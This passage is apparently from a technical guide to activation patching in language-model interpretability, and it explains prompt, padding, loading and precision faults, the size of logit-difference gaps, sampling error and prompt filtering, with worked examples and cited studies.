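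Even where the processed weights are mathematically equivalent to the originals, the computer rounds them differently. The effect is usually tiny, but it can grow in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token to a few of many MLPs, and a small error can change which ones they select. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 in the logits of Mixtral, one such model, at half precision. It recommends skipping the weight processing or using higher precision.

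### Faults in the prompt

Many developers train their models with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the start of every text. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy often puts most of its weight on the first position. If the BOS token is missing, the first real word receives that weight instead, and the heads tend to lose information from it. This would do most harm in a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", where the answer depends on the first word. *Why do LLMs attend to first token*, a research summary, reports that performance collapses when a model that always had the token in training runs without it.

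MIT HAN Lab describes a related failure in long conversations. The models produced gibberish when software discarded the oldest tokens to save memory, and keeping just the first four tokens prevented this.

Libraries differ in whether they add the BOS token. HookedTransformer adds it by default, even for models that weren't trained with it, with exceptions such as Bloom. GPT-2's Hugging Face tokenizer doesn't add it. The same sentence can therefore become different token ids in the two libraries, and a researcher who compares their outputs may attribute the difference to the model's weights. A prompt can also end up with two BOS tokens if its text already includes one and the tokenizer adds another. Printing the prompt's tokens shows whether the BOS token is missing or duplicated.

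The default can also select the wrong answer tokens. pbalogh's script gets Mary's id with `model.to_tokens(" Mary", prepend_bos=False)[0, 0]`, which takes the first token of the encoded name. Without `prepend_bos=False`, the first token would be BOS for both names, and the LD would be exactly 0 on every prompt.

The space before Mary in that script also matters. GPT-2's tokenizer normally attaches a space to the word that follows it, so "Mary" and " Mary" are encoded differently, and the expected continuation of "gave a drink to" is " Mary". If the researcher leaves out the space, the logit difference compares two continuations that the model almost never produces there, but its size and sign can still look plausible. Both answers then have probabilities near zero, while the name with the space ranks high. Ending the prompt with a space causes a similar problem, because the model normally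 produces that space as part of " Mary". Printing the top five predictions in quotation marks makes both faults easy to see.

nnterp, the tool that Dumas describes, has a class that tracks the first token of each answer both with and without the space. This avoids the fault but isn't always precise. For "Lyon", it tracks " Lyo" and "Ly", which can also begin other words.

Chat models need a template, a fixed set of markers that shows where each message starts and ends and who wrote it. If the researcher omits it, the model may continue the question instead of answering it. If both the researcher and the library apply it, the prompt contains one set of markers inside another. Both versions are valid input, so neither causes an error. CircuitKIT detects templates automatically, so the researcher needs to know whether a prompt already has one. The easiest test is to turn the final token ids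 back into text, read all of it and compare it with the output of the tokenizer's own template function. According to TransformerLens, tokenizer behaviour varies between models of the same architecture, so settings that work for one may be wrong for another.

### Padding and position numbers

Prompts in a batch must have the same length, so software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. An attention mask stops the model from attending to the padding, but the padding can still shift the position numbers of the real tokens. In *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, wangkuiyi gave GPT-2 the text "Hello, my dog is cute", and the model continued, "I'm not sure if she's a puppy." With four masked padding tokens on the left, it continued with "hello hello hello".

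GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each position number. A developer explains in *Batch generation with GPT2* that the model used to number positions from 0 even when the first ones were padding. After four padding tokens, "Hello" received the vector for position 4 instead of position 0. Hugging Face's `generate()` function now corrects the numbers if it receives the attention mask, but another user in the same discussion notes that GPT-2's own code doesn't use the mask to correct them when it is called without `generate()`. Patching usually calls the model directly, so the researcher has to supply the correct numbers.

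Padding on the right keeps the position numbers correct, but it puts padding in the last position of the shorter prompts in a batch. A script that reads the logits there gets the prediction after the padding instead of after the prompt's final words, such as "gave a drink to". HookedTransformer pads on the right unless the tokenizer or the researcher specifies otherwise.

In both cases, the model handles the longest prompt in the batch correctly but may fail on the shorter ones. A user can test for this by running a short prompt alone and then in a batch with longer ones, and comparing the logits after its last real token.

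However, a test at one length may not be enough. In *Bug Report*, atbolsh tried 13 amounts of padding on a 282-token prompt for Gemma 4 12B that included an image. For 12 of them, the largest change in any logit was between 0.4 and 0.7. With seven padding tokens, it was 40.2, and the top prediction changed from a normal word to an audio marker. atbolsh later found that the fault occurred only when the padded length was one more than a multiple of 32, such as 289. A Google representative confirmed that the company could reproduce it. Prompts without images were unaffected, so the fault wouldn't disturb an ordinary text experiment, but it shows why the test should use the actual experiment's batch lengths.

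### Faults in the loaded model

Wrong weights can be hard to notice because the model still produces fluent text. HookedTransformer can load an intermediate training checkpoint by its position in a list or by its training step. If the researcher gives both, HookedTransformer uses the position and ignores the step.

Researchers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights stored separately from the base model. If they load only the base model, or copy its weights into an interpretability tool without first merging the adapter, they study the model as it was before fine-tuning. The loaded model's logits will match the base model's almost exactly, so the best test is to compare them with those of both the base model and the fine-tuned reference. Merging can also go wrong. In June 2024, a Hugging Face user opened an issue titled "merge_and_unload for a quantized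 model ruins its quality". A title is weak evidence, but comparing the logits before and after merging takes little effort.

A model can load with the right weights but the wrong settings. The code in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* loads a modified GPT-2 into HookedTransformer under the name "gpt2", and the library then overwrites a constant called epsilon. LayerNorm adds epsilon to the variance before taking the square root and dividing, normally just to avoid dividing by zero. In the modified model, epsilon is 10¹², so LayerNorm divides everything by about a million and no longer adjusts to its input. Restoring the usual value would switch normalisation back on, so the code resets epsilon to 10¹² by hand and prints logits from both versions for comparison.

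An attention implementation can also omit part of the architecture. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for instance, have attention sinks built in, as MIT HAN Lab notes. Each head has a learned number s in the denominator of its attention weights:

weight on token i = e^(score i) / (e^s + Σ e^(score))

This lets a head put little weight on every token. Suppose three tokens each have a score of 0, and s is 2. Each token gets a weight of about 0.10, and together they get 0.29. If the implementation leaves out s, each gets 0.33, and the head's output is about 3.5 times as large. The code still produces valid attention weights, so it raises no error.

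According to TransformerLens, a head's attention can collapse onto a single token if the softcap on Gemma 2's attention scores is missing. In models that encode positions by rotating the vectors a head compares, a wrong rotation setting makes the final logits wrong, even though the vectors are correct before the rotation. Leaving out the sliding window, which limits how far back a head can attend, has no effect until the prompt is longer than the window.

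TransformerLens gives a quick check that runs a single token through both implementations, which can reveal faults in the embeddings, MLPs or normalisation. It can't reveal faults in the rotation, softcap or window, because a lone token can attend only to itself and its attention weight is always 1. The guide recommends starting with one token, then using 5 to 10, and then longer prompts.

### Comparing with the reference implementation

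The two implementations must run under the same conditions. TransformerLens's recommended settings are 32-bit precision, unprocessed weights and the "eager" attention code, which computes attention step by step instead of using an optimised routine. Dropout, which adds randomness during training, must be off. If the copy runs on a graphics processor, it's worth running the reference on the CPU, since a faulty backend could corrupt both in the same way if both used it.

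Both implementations should receive the same token ids, because their tokenizers could convert the same text into different ids. This comparison can't detect a fault in the prompt, since both implementations would process the same wrong tokens and their outputs would still match. The prompt therefore needs its own checks first.

Three measures are useful:

- The largest logit difference is the biggest gap between the two models' logits for the same token. It is the most sensitive of the three, but it also registers harmless shifts, such as those from centring the output matrix.
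- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the copy's probabilities q are from the reference's probabilities p. It is Σ p ln(p / q) over the vocabulary, and it is 0 if they are identical. It ignores shifts that affect all logits equally.
- Top-1 agreement is how often both models rank the same token first. It is easy to interpret but can miss large errors, and it can fall because of rounding when two tokens are nearly tied.

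None of these comparisons with the reference model replaces checking the LD. Suppose the reference gives logits of 5 for Mary, 3 for John and 9 for "the", and a faulty copy gives 3, 5 and 9. Top-1 agreement is perfect because both rank "the" first, and the KL divergence is only 0.03 because the two names have little probability. But the LD, Mary's logit minus John's, has changed from 2 to −2. The largest change in any single token's logit is 2, which does reveal the fault.

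AWS's *Deep dive*, a guide for engineers moving models to Amazon's own chips, accepts a top-1 agreement above 50% if the model also passes the guide's other tests. That may be reasonable for serving a model at reduced precision, but it is much too lenient for a patching study, where the copy should agree on nearly every prompt. The guide's practice of giving all the models the same preceding text at each step is worth adopting for answers of several tokens, because it stops an early disagreement from changing every later prediction.

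If the logits disagree, you can compare the two models layer by layer to find where the difference starts. For example, if it starts at the embeddings of a Gemma model, the copy may have omitted a scaling step. AWS checks whether the error persists in later layers. An error that persists suggests a real fault, while one that disappears at the next layer suggests that the script compared activations that don't correspond.

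Comparing weights isn't enough to show that two copies of a model behave the same way. *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16* (2025) describes two copies of a model converted to 16-bit precision by different routes. All 273 sets of weights matched within a small tolerance, but the layer outputs increasingly diverged over 30 layers, which the post attributes to rounding. Comparing stored weights can also miss differences in constants that the code computes at load time, such as rotation frequencies.

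### How large a mismatch is acceptable?

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two correct implementations can disagree slightly if they add numbers in a different order. TransformerLens reports typical limits for its own comparisons with Hugging Face. In 32-bit precision with eager attention, the largest logit difference is usually below 0.00005, and a difference of 0.0001 or more is suspicious. The typical limit is 0.0005 with PyTorch's optimised attention routine and 0.01 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format.

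The bfloat16 limit doesn't apply to every model. In atbolsh's tests, which used bfloat16 and the optimised routine, harmless changes in padding moved some logits by about 0.5, and the top logits were around 27. Bfloat16 has eight significant binary digits, so the numbers it can store between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. A tolerance of 0.01 would therefore require two logits in that range to be identical.

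AWS avoids a fixed limit by measuring how much precision the reference itself loses. It runs the reference in 32-bit precision and again in bfloat16, then runs the copy in bfloat16, and calculates

R = (distance from copy to 32-bit reference) / (distance from bfloat16 reference to 32-bit reference)

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If the distance from the 32-bit reference is 0.42 for the copy and 0.40 for the bfloat16 reference, R is 0.42/0.40 = 1.05, so the copy's errors are about as large as rounding alone would produce. AWS accepts values below 1.2 and treats values far above 10 as a sign of a missing or wrong calculation.

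TransformerLens recommends running both versions in 64-bit precision to tell rounding from a bug. A rounding difference shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude, while a difference caused by a bug stays about the same. Even 32-bit precision can help. In *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a user found that Hugging Face and vLLM, a fast engine for running models, gave different log-probabilities, and that the differences almost vanished in 32-bit precision. This matters to anyone who measures the baseline with vLLM and patches with Hugging Face code.

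How much rounding matters for patching depends on the clean-corrupted gap. If each logit can be wrong by ε, an LD can be wrong by 2ε, and the numerator of the normalised effect, which contains two LDs, by 4ε. Dividing by the gap gives the largest error this can cause in the effect, ignoring errors in the gap itself:

| Error in each logit (ε) | Gap of 7 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
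| 0.00005 | 0.00003 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 2 | 20 |

An error of 0.01 per logit is negligible when the gap is about 7, as it was for GPT-2 small on its IOI prompts. If the gap is only 0.1, the same error could, in the worst case, make a component with no effect appear to recover 40% of the behaviour, though errors will often partly cancel.

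Quantisation usually causes larger changes because it stores weights in as few as 4 bits. HookedTransformer rejects 8-bit models and accepts 4-bit weights only for Llama models. Larson's announcement lists quantised loading as unfinished for TransformerBridge. A quantised model won't match the original within any of these limits, so it is best to treat it as a separate model, run the known-answer test on it and restrict conclusions to it.

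| Fault | Typical symptom | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or doubled BOS token | Poor use of the first word, or positions off by one | Print the prompt's tokens |
| BOS token scored as the answer | LD of exactly 0 on every prompt | Turn the answer ids back into text |
| Missing space in the answer token | Both answers near zero probability, but the spaced answer ranks high | Print the top five predictions in quotation marks |
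| Missing or doubled chat template | The model continues the question, or the prompt contains nested markers | Turn the whole prompt's ids back into text |
| Wrong padding or position numbers | Short prompts fail in a batch but work alone | Run one prompt alone and in a batch |
| Reduced precision | Small logit changes, and near-ties that flip | Repeat a few prompts in 32-bit precision |
| Quantisation | Lower accuracy or a smaller LD than the original | Run the known-answer test on both versions |
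| Missing part of the attention code | One token matches the reference, but longer prompts don't | Compare logits on short and long prompts |
| Wrong checkpoint or unmerged adapter | Fluent text, but logits that match another version | Compare logits with the base and fine-tuned models |
| Faulty hardware backend | Wrong answers on one device only | Run one known-answer prompt on the CPU |

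## How large must the logit difference be?

A model can pass the known-answer test and match its reference implementation even if its logit difference (LD) barely changes between the clean and corrupted prompts. The normalised patching effect divides by that change, the clean-corrupted gap, so a small gap inflates every score. Suppose a patch raises the LD by 0.3. If the clean LD is 3.5 and the corrupted LD is −3.5, the gap is 7 and the patch scores 0.3 / 7 ≈ 0.04, which would be almost invisible on a heatmap. If the LDs are 0.2 and −0.1, the gap is 0.3 and the same patch scores 0.3 / 0.3 = 1.0, so it would appear to restore the whole behaviour.

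In a sense it does, but there is very little behaviour to restore. If Mary and John were the only options, an LD of 0.2 would give Mary a probability of 55%, and an LD of −0.1 would give her 48%. The patch shifts her probability by about seven percentage points, and both values are close to chance.

The unnormalised effect, 0.3 in both cases, is often easier to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that the LD is a natural unit for transformers because each component adds to the residual stream, and therefore to the LD. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the LD, whatever the other components do. Its normalised effect would be 0.14 with a gap of 7 and 3.3 with a gap of 0.3, although the head does the same thing in both cases.

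A large gap can also mislead if neither answer is likely. Take the earlier example, with logits of 5 for Mary, 3 for John and 9 for "the", and suppose the corrupted prompt swaps the two names' logits. The LD goes from 2 to −2, a large gap of 4, but the model almost always outputs "the". For cases like this, *Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports the gap in probabilities, which is P(Mary) − P(John) on the clean prompt minus the same difference on the corrupted prompt. In this example, the probability gap is only 0.03. However, probabilities are a poor substitute for logits in the patching itself. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

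### Sampling error

Researchers usually average the logit difference over many prompts, so the mean has sampling error. If the logit difference has standard deviation s across n independent prompts, the standard error of the mean is s / √n, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean.

Suppose s is 2 and there are 100 prompts. The standard error is 0.2, so the interval is about 6.6 to 7.4 for the mean gap of 7, and about −0.1 to 0.7 for the mean gap of 0.3. The second interval includes zero, so the data don't show that the corruption lowers the LD. Dividing an effect of 0.3 by a gap of 0.7 gives 0.43, dividing it by 0.1 gives 3, and dividing it by −0.1 gives −3.

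To find how many prompts would bring the standard error down to 10% of the gap G, set s / √n ≤ 0.1G and solve for n:

n ≥ 100 × (s / G)²

For a gap of 7, this is 100 × (2/7)² ≈ 8.2, so nine prompts are enough. For a gap of 0.3, it is 100 × (2/0.3)² ≈ 4,444.4, so about 4,450 are needed. Halving the gap quadruples the number of prompts needed. The 10% target is arbitrary. At that target, if the gap is wrong by one standard error, a score that should be 0.50 comes out as about 0.45 or 0.56.

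Only the ratio of the gap to its standard deviation matters. The last column of this table assumes that the gaps are normally distributed.

| Mean gap / standard deviation | Prompts for a 10% standard error | Prompts where the gap is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 9 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 100 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 31% |
| 0.15 | 4,445 | 44% |

Published studies use very different numbers of prompts. Zhang and Nanda averaged their indirect object identification (IOI) results across 500 prompts, which meets the 10% target if the mean gap is at least 0.45 standard deviations. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how a Qwen model chooses between sooner and later rewards, and ranked components in one patching experiment using 71 pairs of prompts. With 71 pairs, the mean gap must be at least 1.2 standard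 deviations to meet the same target.

These numbers are minimums. Nine prompts are too few to estimate the standard deviation reliably or to cover different wordings. The formula also assumes independent prompts, and 4,450 sentences built from 15 templates are not independent. The solution is to treat the template as the unit of analysis. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, because many of their factual prompts were about the same relation, such as citizenship. For some analyses, they averaged the results within each relation and then calculated intervals by bootstrapping over relations, which means redrawing the relations at random with replacement many times and measuring how much the mean varies.

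Using more prompts makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't make the gap larger. With 4,450 prompts, the interval for the small gap would be about 0.24 to 0.36, which excludes zero, but the corruption would still raise the LD on roughly 44% of the prompts. The corruption may lower the LD with some templates and raise it with others, in which case the mean describes neither group. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) makes a related point about the scores used to find circuits: if the result changes a lot when researchers redraw the dataset, the scores vary widely between inputs and their average is unreliable.

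### Averaging ratios and dividing averages

With several prompts, a researcher can divide each prompt's effect by its gap and average the scores, or average the effects and gaps first and then divide. Suppose two prompts have gaps of 6 and 0.1, and a patch raises the LD by 0.6 on the first and 0.1 on the second. Dividing first gives scores of 0.1 and 1.0, which average 0.55. Averaging first gives 0.35 / 3.05 ≈ 0.11.

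The second method is the same as averaging the scores with each prompt weighted by its gap:

(6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.0) / 6.1 ≈ 0.11

Dividing the averages gives the first prompt 98% of the weight. That makes sense if the aim is to explain where most of the LD comes from, but the second prompt barely affects the result. Averaging the scores treats both prompts equally but is very sensitive to small gaps. If the second gap were 0.01 instead of 0.1 and its effect stayed the same, the mean score would jump from 0.55 to 5.05, while dividing the averages would give 0.12. Collecting more prompts may not help. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains, a ratio whose denominator could be zero has no finite variance, so an occasional huge value can dominate the mean however many prompts there are.

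The order of averaging and dividing affects published results. Wang and colleagues averaged before dividing when they measured the faithfulness of their IOI circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that this gives a lower score than averaging each prompt's percentage. It also reports that the percentages for the middle half of the prompts span up to 50 percentage points, with several extreme outliers beyond that range. It concludes that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual prompts.

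Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, are less worried about the outliers. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance between a circuit's normalised score and 1, on GPT-2 small's ability to match verbs to subjects ("The book on the table" needs a singular verb). Even when they found a separate circuit for every prompt, one prompt scored about 20, while most prompts with the same template scored close to 0. The worst scores tended to come from the prompts with the smallest gaps. When they compared the circuit's output with the full model's directly, without the division, the larger discrepancies were on prompts with large gaps. The extreme scores therefore came mostly from dividing by a small gap.

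Wu and colleagues also found that when the gap is small, the model's response is spread over more connections, so a circuit of a given size captures a smaller share of it. A bad score on a small-gap prompt may therefore partly reflect what the circuit misses, as well as division by a small number. Plotting both the score and the discrepancy before division against each prompt's gap shows how much of the spread in scores comes from division.

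Dividing averages doesn't help if the average gap is close to zero. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates how far apart two measurements of the same circuit's faithfulness can be when only the sample of test prompts changes. The median across task variants was 5.6 percentage points, but the estimate for one variant, a question about two coloured boxes given to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was about 122 points. On that variant, an empty circuit, with nothing from the clean run left in place, scored almost the same as the full model, so the denominator was close to zero. The paper treats that variant as having no usable estimate.

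Researchers have tried several ways to handle small denominators. The code in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), a study of a non-transformer language model, replaces a gap of exactly 0 with 1. This prevents a division error, but dividing by a gap of 0.001 still multiplies the effect by a thousand. The code also takes the absolute value of the gap, so that raising the LD always raises the score, even on prompts the model gets wrong. Taking the absolute value would have exposed the swapped answer tokens in the first section's table, because the patch that moved the LD from 3 to −1.5 would have scored −0.75 instead of 0.75.

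*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops pairs with small denominators, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one task. This makes the ratios stable, but the results then describe only the remaining prompts.

Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) avoid the ratio in the main results of *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* They patched models that judge whether two passages have the same author, and some of these models give scores so close together that tiny changes become enormous percentages. They instead report how often the patched model ranks the same-author passage above the other one, and the raw change in score. The ranking measure can't produce enormous values, but it misses partial effects. For example, in the IOI task, a patch that moved the LD from −3 to −0.1 would count as no recovery.

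### Damage that looks like recovery

A large, precisely measured gap doesn't prevent the false positive described earlier, in which a patch raises the LD by flattening the output. If the patch makes Mary and John equally likely, the patched LD is 0 and the score is:

(0 − corrupted LD) / (clean LD − corrupted LD)

A patched run with a logit difference of zero has a normalised score of 0.5 whenever the clean and corrupted logit differences are equally far from zero on opposite sides, so baselines of 3.5 and −3.5 give the same score as 0.1 and −0.1. With other baselines, the score depends on where zero falls between them.

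| Clean LD | Corrupted LD | Score of a patch that makes the answers equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | −3.5 | 0.50 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | −6 | 0.86 |

The second row is what you would expect when the corrupted prompt replaces all the names with unrelated ones. An advantage of this kind of corruption is that damage to the model is much less likely to look like recovery. The last row is the most dangerous because the model only slightly prefers the right answer on the clean prompt but strongly prefers the other one on the corrupted prompt. A patch that merely broke the model would therefore look like nearly full recovery.

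To catch such damage, Heimersheim and Nanda check each answer's logit or log-probability separately. Log-probabilities are easier to compare between runs, because shifts that affect every logit equally don't change them. In Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03 on the corrupted prompts. Suppose John has 0.6 there, and that the clean prompt reverses the two values. Two very different patches could then give an LD of 0:

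| Run | Log-probability of Mary | Log-probability of John | LD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | −3.5 | −0.5 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Patch that restores half the LD (both names at 0.3) | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Patch that makes all 50,257 tokens equally likely | −10.8 | −10.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clean | −0.5 | −3.5 | 3.0 | 1 |

The first patch raises Mary's log-probability by 2.3, and the second lowers it by 7.3.

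Milder damage is harder to recognise. If the patch flattens the output slightly, some of John's probability goes to other tokens, which may include Mary. If it does, Mary's log-probability rises even though the patch restored no information about the right answer. One way to check is to track a name that appears in neither prompt, such as Alice. Slight flattening would raise Alice's log-probability too, whereas a patch that carries information about the right answer should mainly raise Mary's.

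Lu and colleagues applied both kinds of check to mixture-of-experts models. They added noise to the subject's encoding, then tested whether a single expert, one of the MLPs that such a model selects for a token, could restore the fact. For example, the model should complete "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" with Virginia rather than Milan. In a Qwen3 model with 128 experts per layer, restoring one expert's contribution raised the LD by 0.463 on average, with 0.394 coming from a higher logit for the right answer and only 0.069 from a lower logit for the wrong one. The right answer's probability rose in 67% of cases, but it never became the model's top prediction. When they inserted the same expert's contribution from a different fact, the LD fell by 0.032. General damage or a general boost to the model would probably have had a similar effect whichever fact the contribution came from.

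### Thresholds in use

*Anti-Patterns & Common Mistakes*, a teaching text on mechanistic interpretability, recommends testing the model before any analysis and includes code that prints a warning if accuracy is below 90%. It explains that a researcher may be analysing noise if the model is right only 60% of the time. This concern is reasonable, but the text gives no evidence for choosing 90% over, say, 75%, the cut-off in the MIB benchmark. Accuracy also doesn't determine the size of the gap. A model whose LD is 0.1 on every clean prompt and −0.1 on every corrupted one always ranks the two answers correctly, but its gap is only 0.2. Conversely, Zhang and Nanda's factual-recall experiments would fail the 90% test, because GPT-2 XL got only 49% of the prompts right.

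Lu and colleagues kept a fact only if the clean logit difference was at least 1.0, which makes the right answer at least 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one, and the noise lowered it by at least 0.5. They also required both answers to be single tokens. To get 256 usable facts, they went through 390 for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral, an older model with eight experts per layer.

The second threshold is lenient. A fact with a clean LD of 4 and a noised LD of 3.5 would pass, even though the right answer still has a much higher logit than the wrong one after the corruption. Lu and colleagues also drew noise only once per fact and used that draw both to decide whether the fact qualified and to run the experiment, so some of the facts that qualified might have failed with a different draw.

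They did test whether their conclusions depended on these thresholds, by halving them to 0.5 and 0.25 and collecting 512 facts per model. Of the 256 facts they set aside for validation, only 15 had been among the original 256. The results were similar. In Qwen3, the chosen expert outperformed other active experts in its layer by 0.36, compared with 0.40 before. In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the alternative by 0.124, compared with 0.175 before, though the new interval (−0.270 to 0.014) no longer excluded zero.

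This is the closest any of these sources comes to justifying a threshold empirically, but it suggests only that the main result doesn't depend on choosing 1.0 over 0.5. It doesn't show that results become unreliable below either value. The relaxed set also includes facts that would have passed the original filter, so a problem with the weaker cases might not show in the overall result. A better test would analyse only the facts that fall between the two sets of thresholds.

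Other studies put a threshold on the effect of the patch instead of the baseline. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) patched activations from prompts that state a constraint explicitly into prompts where the constraint either still applied or had been removed. To count as a success, a patch had to shift the log-probability difference between the right answer and a tempting shortcut by more than 1.0 where the constraint applied, but not where it had been removed. The threshold was set in advance, taking into account that the typical spread of the difference was about 3. This explains the order of magnitude and rules out choosing a convenient number afterwards, but doesn't show that 1.0 separates real effects from spurious ones.

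Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads, to avoid judging heatmaps by eye. This rule doesn't reveal when the gap is small. Dividing every head's effect by the same gap rescales the mean and the standard deviation equally, so the same heads are detected whether the gap is 7 or 0.3. The rule will also usually detect some heads. If the effects of GPT-2 small's 144 heads were random draws from a normal distribution, about seven would qualify.

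### A fixed cut-off or an interval

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* uses no fixed minimum. It reports a ratio only if the denominator's interval excludes zero, and otherwise states that the reference is unusable. This rule comes from Fieller's method for putting an interval around a ratio. In patching, the method tests a candidate score r by calculating, for each prompt, the patch's effect minus r times the gap. If the interval for the mean of these values includes zero, r is compatible with the data. The range of compatible scores is finite only if the interval for the gap excludes zero. With the gap of 0.3 and 100 prompts, the data would put no limit on how large the score could be.

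This rule is justified mathematically, so unlike a fixed cut-off, it doesn't depend on the model or the task. In IOI, swapping the second subject moves GPT-2 small's LD from roughly 3.5 to −3.5, while replacing all the names moves it to about 0. With a minimum gap of 5, the first experiment would pass and the second would fail, although the model and its behaviour on the clean prompt are the same in both.

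But requiring the interval to exclude zero is a weak test. With a standard deviation of 2, an observed gap of 0.3 would pass with 171 prompts, even though the standard error would be about half the gap. One of the denominators in the misalignment paper has an interval from 0.0155 to 0.0376, which excludes zero. But the upper end is 2.4 times the lower end, so any ratio that uses this denominator is uncertain by a similar factor. Almost any non-zero gap will pass with enough prompts, so passing doesn't show that the behaviour is large enough to be worth explaining. Researchers can check that by setting a minimum gap before the experiment, provided they present it as a judgement about what matters rather than as a property of patching.

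Raw effects show how large the behaviour is, but they also depend on how strong the corruption was. Lu and colleagues varied the noise while patching the same Qwen3 expert. The last column, which isn't in their paper, is the mean effect divided by the mean fall in LD.

| Noise level | Fall in LD caused by noise | LD restored by the expert (95% interval) | Share of the fall restored |
|---|---|---|---|
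| 1 | 1.26 | 0.098 (0.040 to 0.165) | 8% |
| 2 | 4.91 | 0.406 (0.280 to 0.546) | 8% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 0.459 (0.339 to 0.587) | 8% |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.478 (0.356 to 0.605) | 8% |

The normalised effect is the same at every noise level, which is a good reason to keep calculating it, since the raw effects alone might suggest that the expert matters five times as much at the highest level as at the lowest. The estimate is less precise at the smallest gap, where the interval is wider relative to the effect and the patch helped in only 43% of cases, compared with 67% at the highest noise level. The table covers one expert in one model, and the average gap never fell below 1, so these results can't show where normalising stops working.

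The interval and the raw values together are therefore more informative than any of the published cut-offs. A researcher can report the clean LD, the corrupted LD, the gap with its interval, and the raw effect of each important patch, and add the normalised effect if the gap's interval excludes zero. The interval for the normalised effect should be calculated by resampling whole prompts, which keeps each prompt's effect paired with its gap. For the weak model at the start of this section, the researcher would report a clean LD of 0.2, a corrupted LD of −0.1, a gap of 0.3 (95% interval −0.1 to 0.7), and a patch effect of 0.3, but no normalised effect because the gap's interval includes zero.

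## Is it enough to keep only the prompts the model answers correctly?

A model can have a large average clean-corrupted gap and still get many individual prompts wrong. Researchers often drop those prompts before patching, so that the logit difference (LD) is positive on every clean prompt and full recovery always means recovery of the right answer. This filtering is useful but not enough, because some of the remaining correct answers may be lucky guesses, and others may come from a shortcut rather than the process the researcher wants to explain.

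### Filtering in practice

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, using prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject, "Space Needle", then restored the original activations one place at a time. Averaged over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall what the model knows about the subject.

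Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that this work covers only facts the model gets right. They count 1,209 such facts for GPT-2 XL in Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset and say the conclusion is based on them, although Meng and colleagues report a sample of 1,000.

Zhang and Nanda filtered one task, arithmetic, in a similar way. They drew 200 prompts for patching GPT-J and discarded those where its top prediction was wrong. They describe no such step for PairedFacts, their 145 pairs of factual prompts. Their main text gives GPT-2 XL's accuracy as 49.0%, but their appendix gives the same number as the average probability of the right token, alongside a mean logit difference of 6.85. The appendix is more likely to be correct, because it reports two other models in the same way.

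If so, the 49.0% doesn't show how many prompts the model got right, because a model that gave every right answer a probability of 49% could rank all of them first. The mean LD is more informative. An LD of 6.85 means the right answer is about 940 times as likely as the answer to the paired prompt, which is a strong baseline for patching.

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) tested a new transformer design by editing a few of its internal features and counting how often the edit changed the answer from the source prompt's to the target prompt's. They kept a pair of prompts only if the model answered the source prompt correctly before the edit. This filter retained 90–98% of pairs for indirect object identification (IOI) and for a task about pronouns ("The nurse said that"), but only 57–77% for greater-than.

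Filtering made sense because an edit counted as a success if the target answer ended up with a higher logit than the source answer. Pairs where the model already gave the target answer the higher logit would have counted as successes without any edit, so including these mistakes would have inflated the results.

But for the greater-than task, the filter left only 17 to 23 pairs per run. With 20 pairs, a success rate of 50% has a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 72%, so only a very large difference between two methods would be distinguishable from chance.

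### How many of the right answers are luck?

A filter can't distinguish a prompt that the model understood from one that it guessed correctly. To estimate how many guesses get through, suppose that the model really does the task on some prompts and guesses on the rest. Let a be the share of prompts it gets right and c the share it would get right by guessing. All the wrong answers are then failed guesses. Since guesses fail at a rate of 1 − c, the model must have guessed on a share (1 − a) / (1 − c) of the prompts, and a fraction c of those guesses were right. Dividing by a gives:

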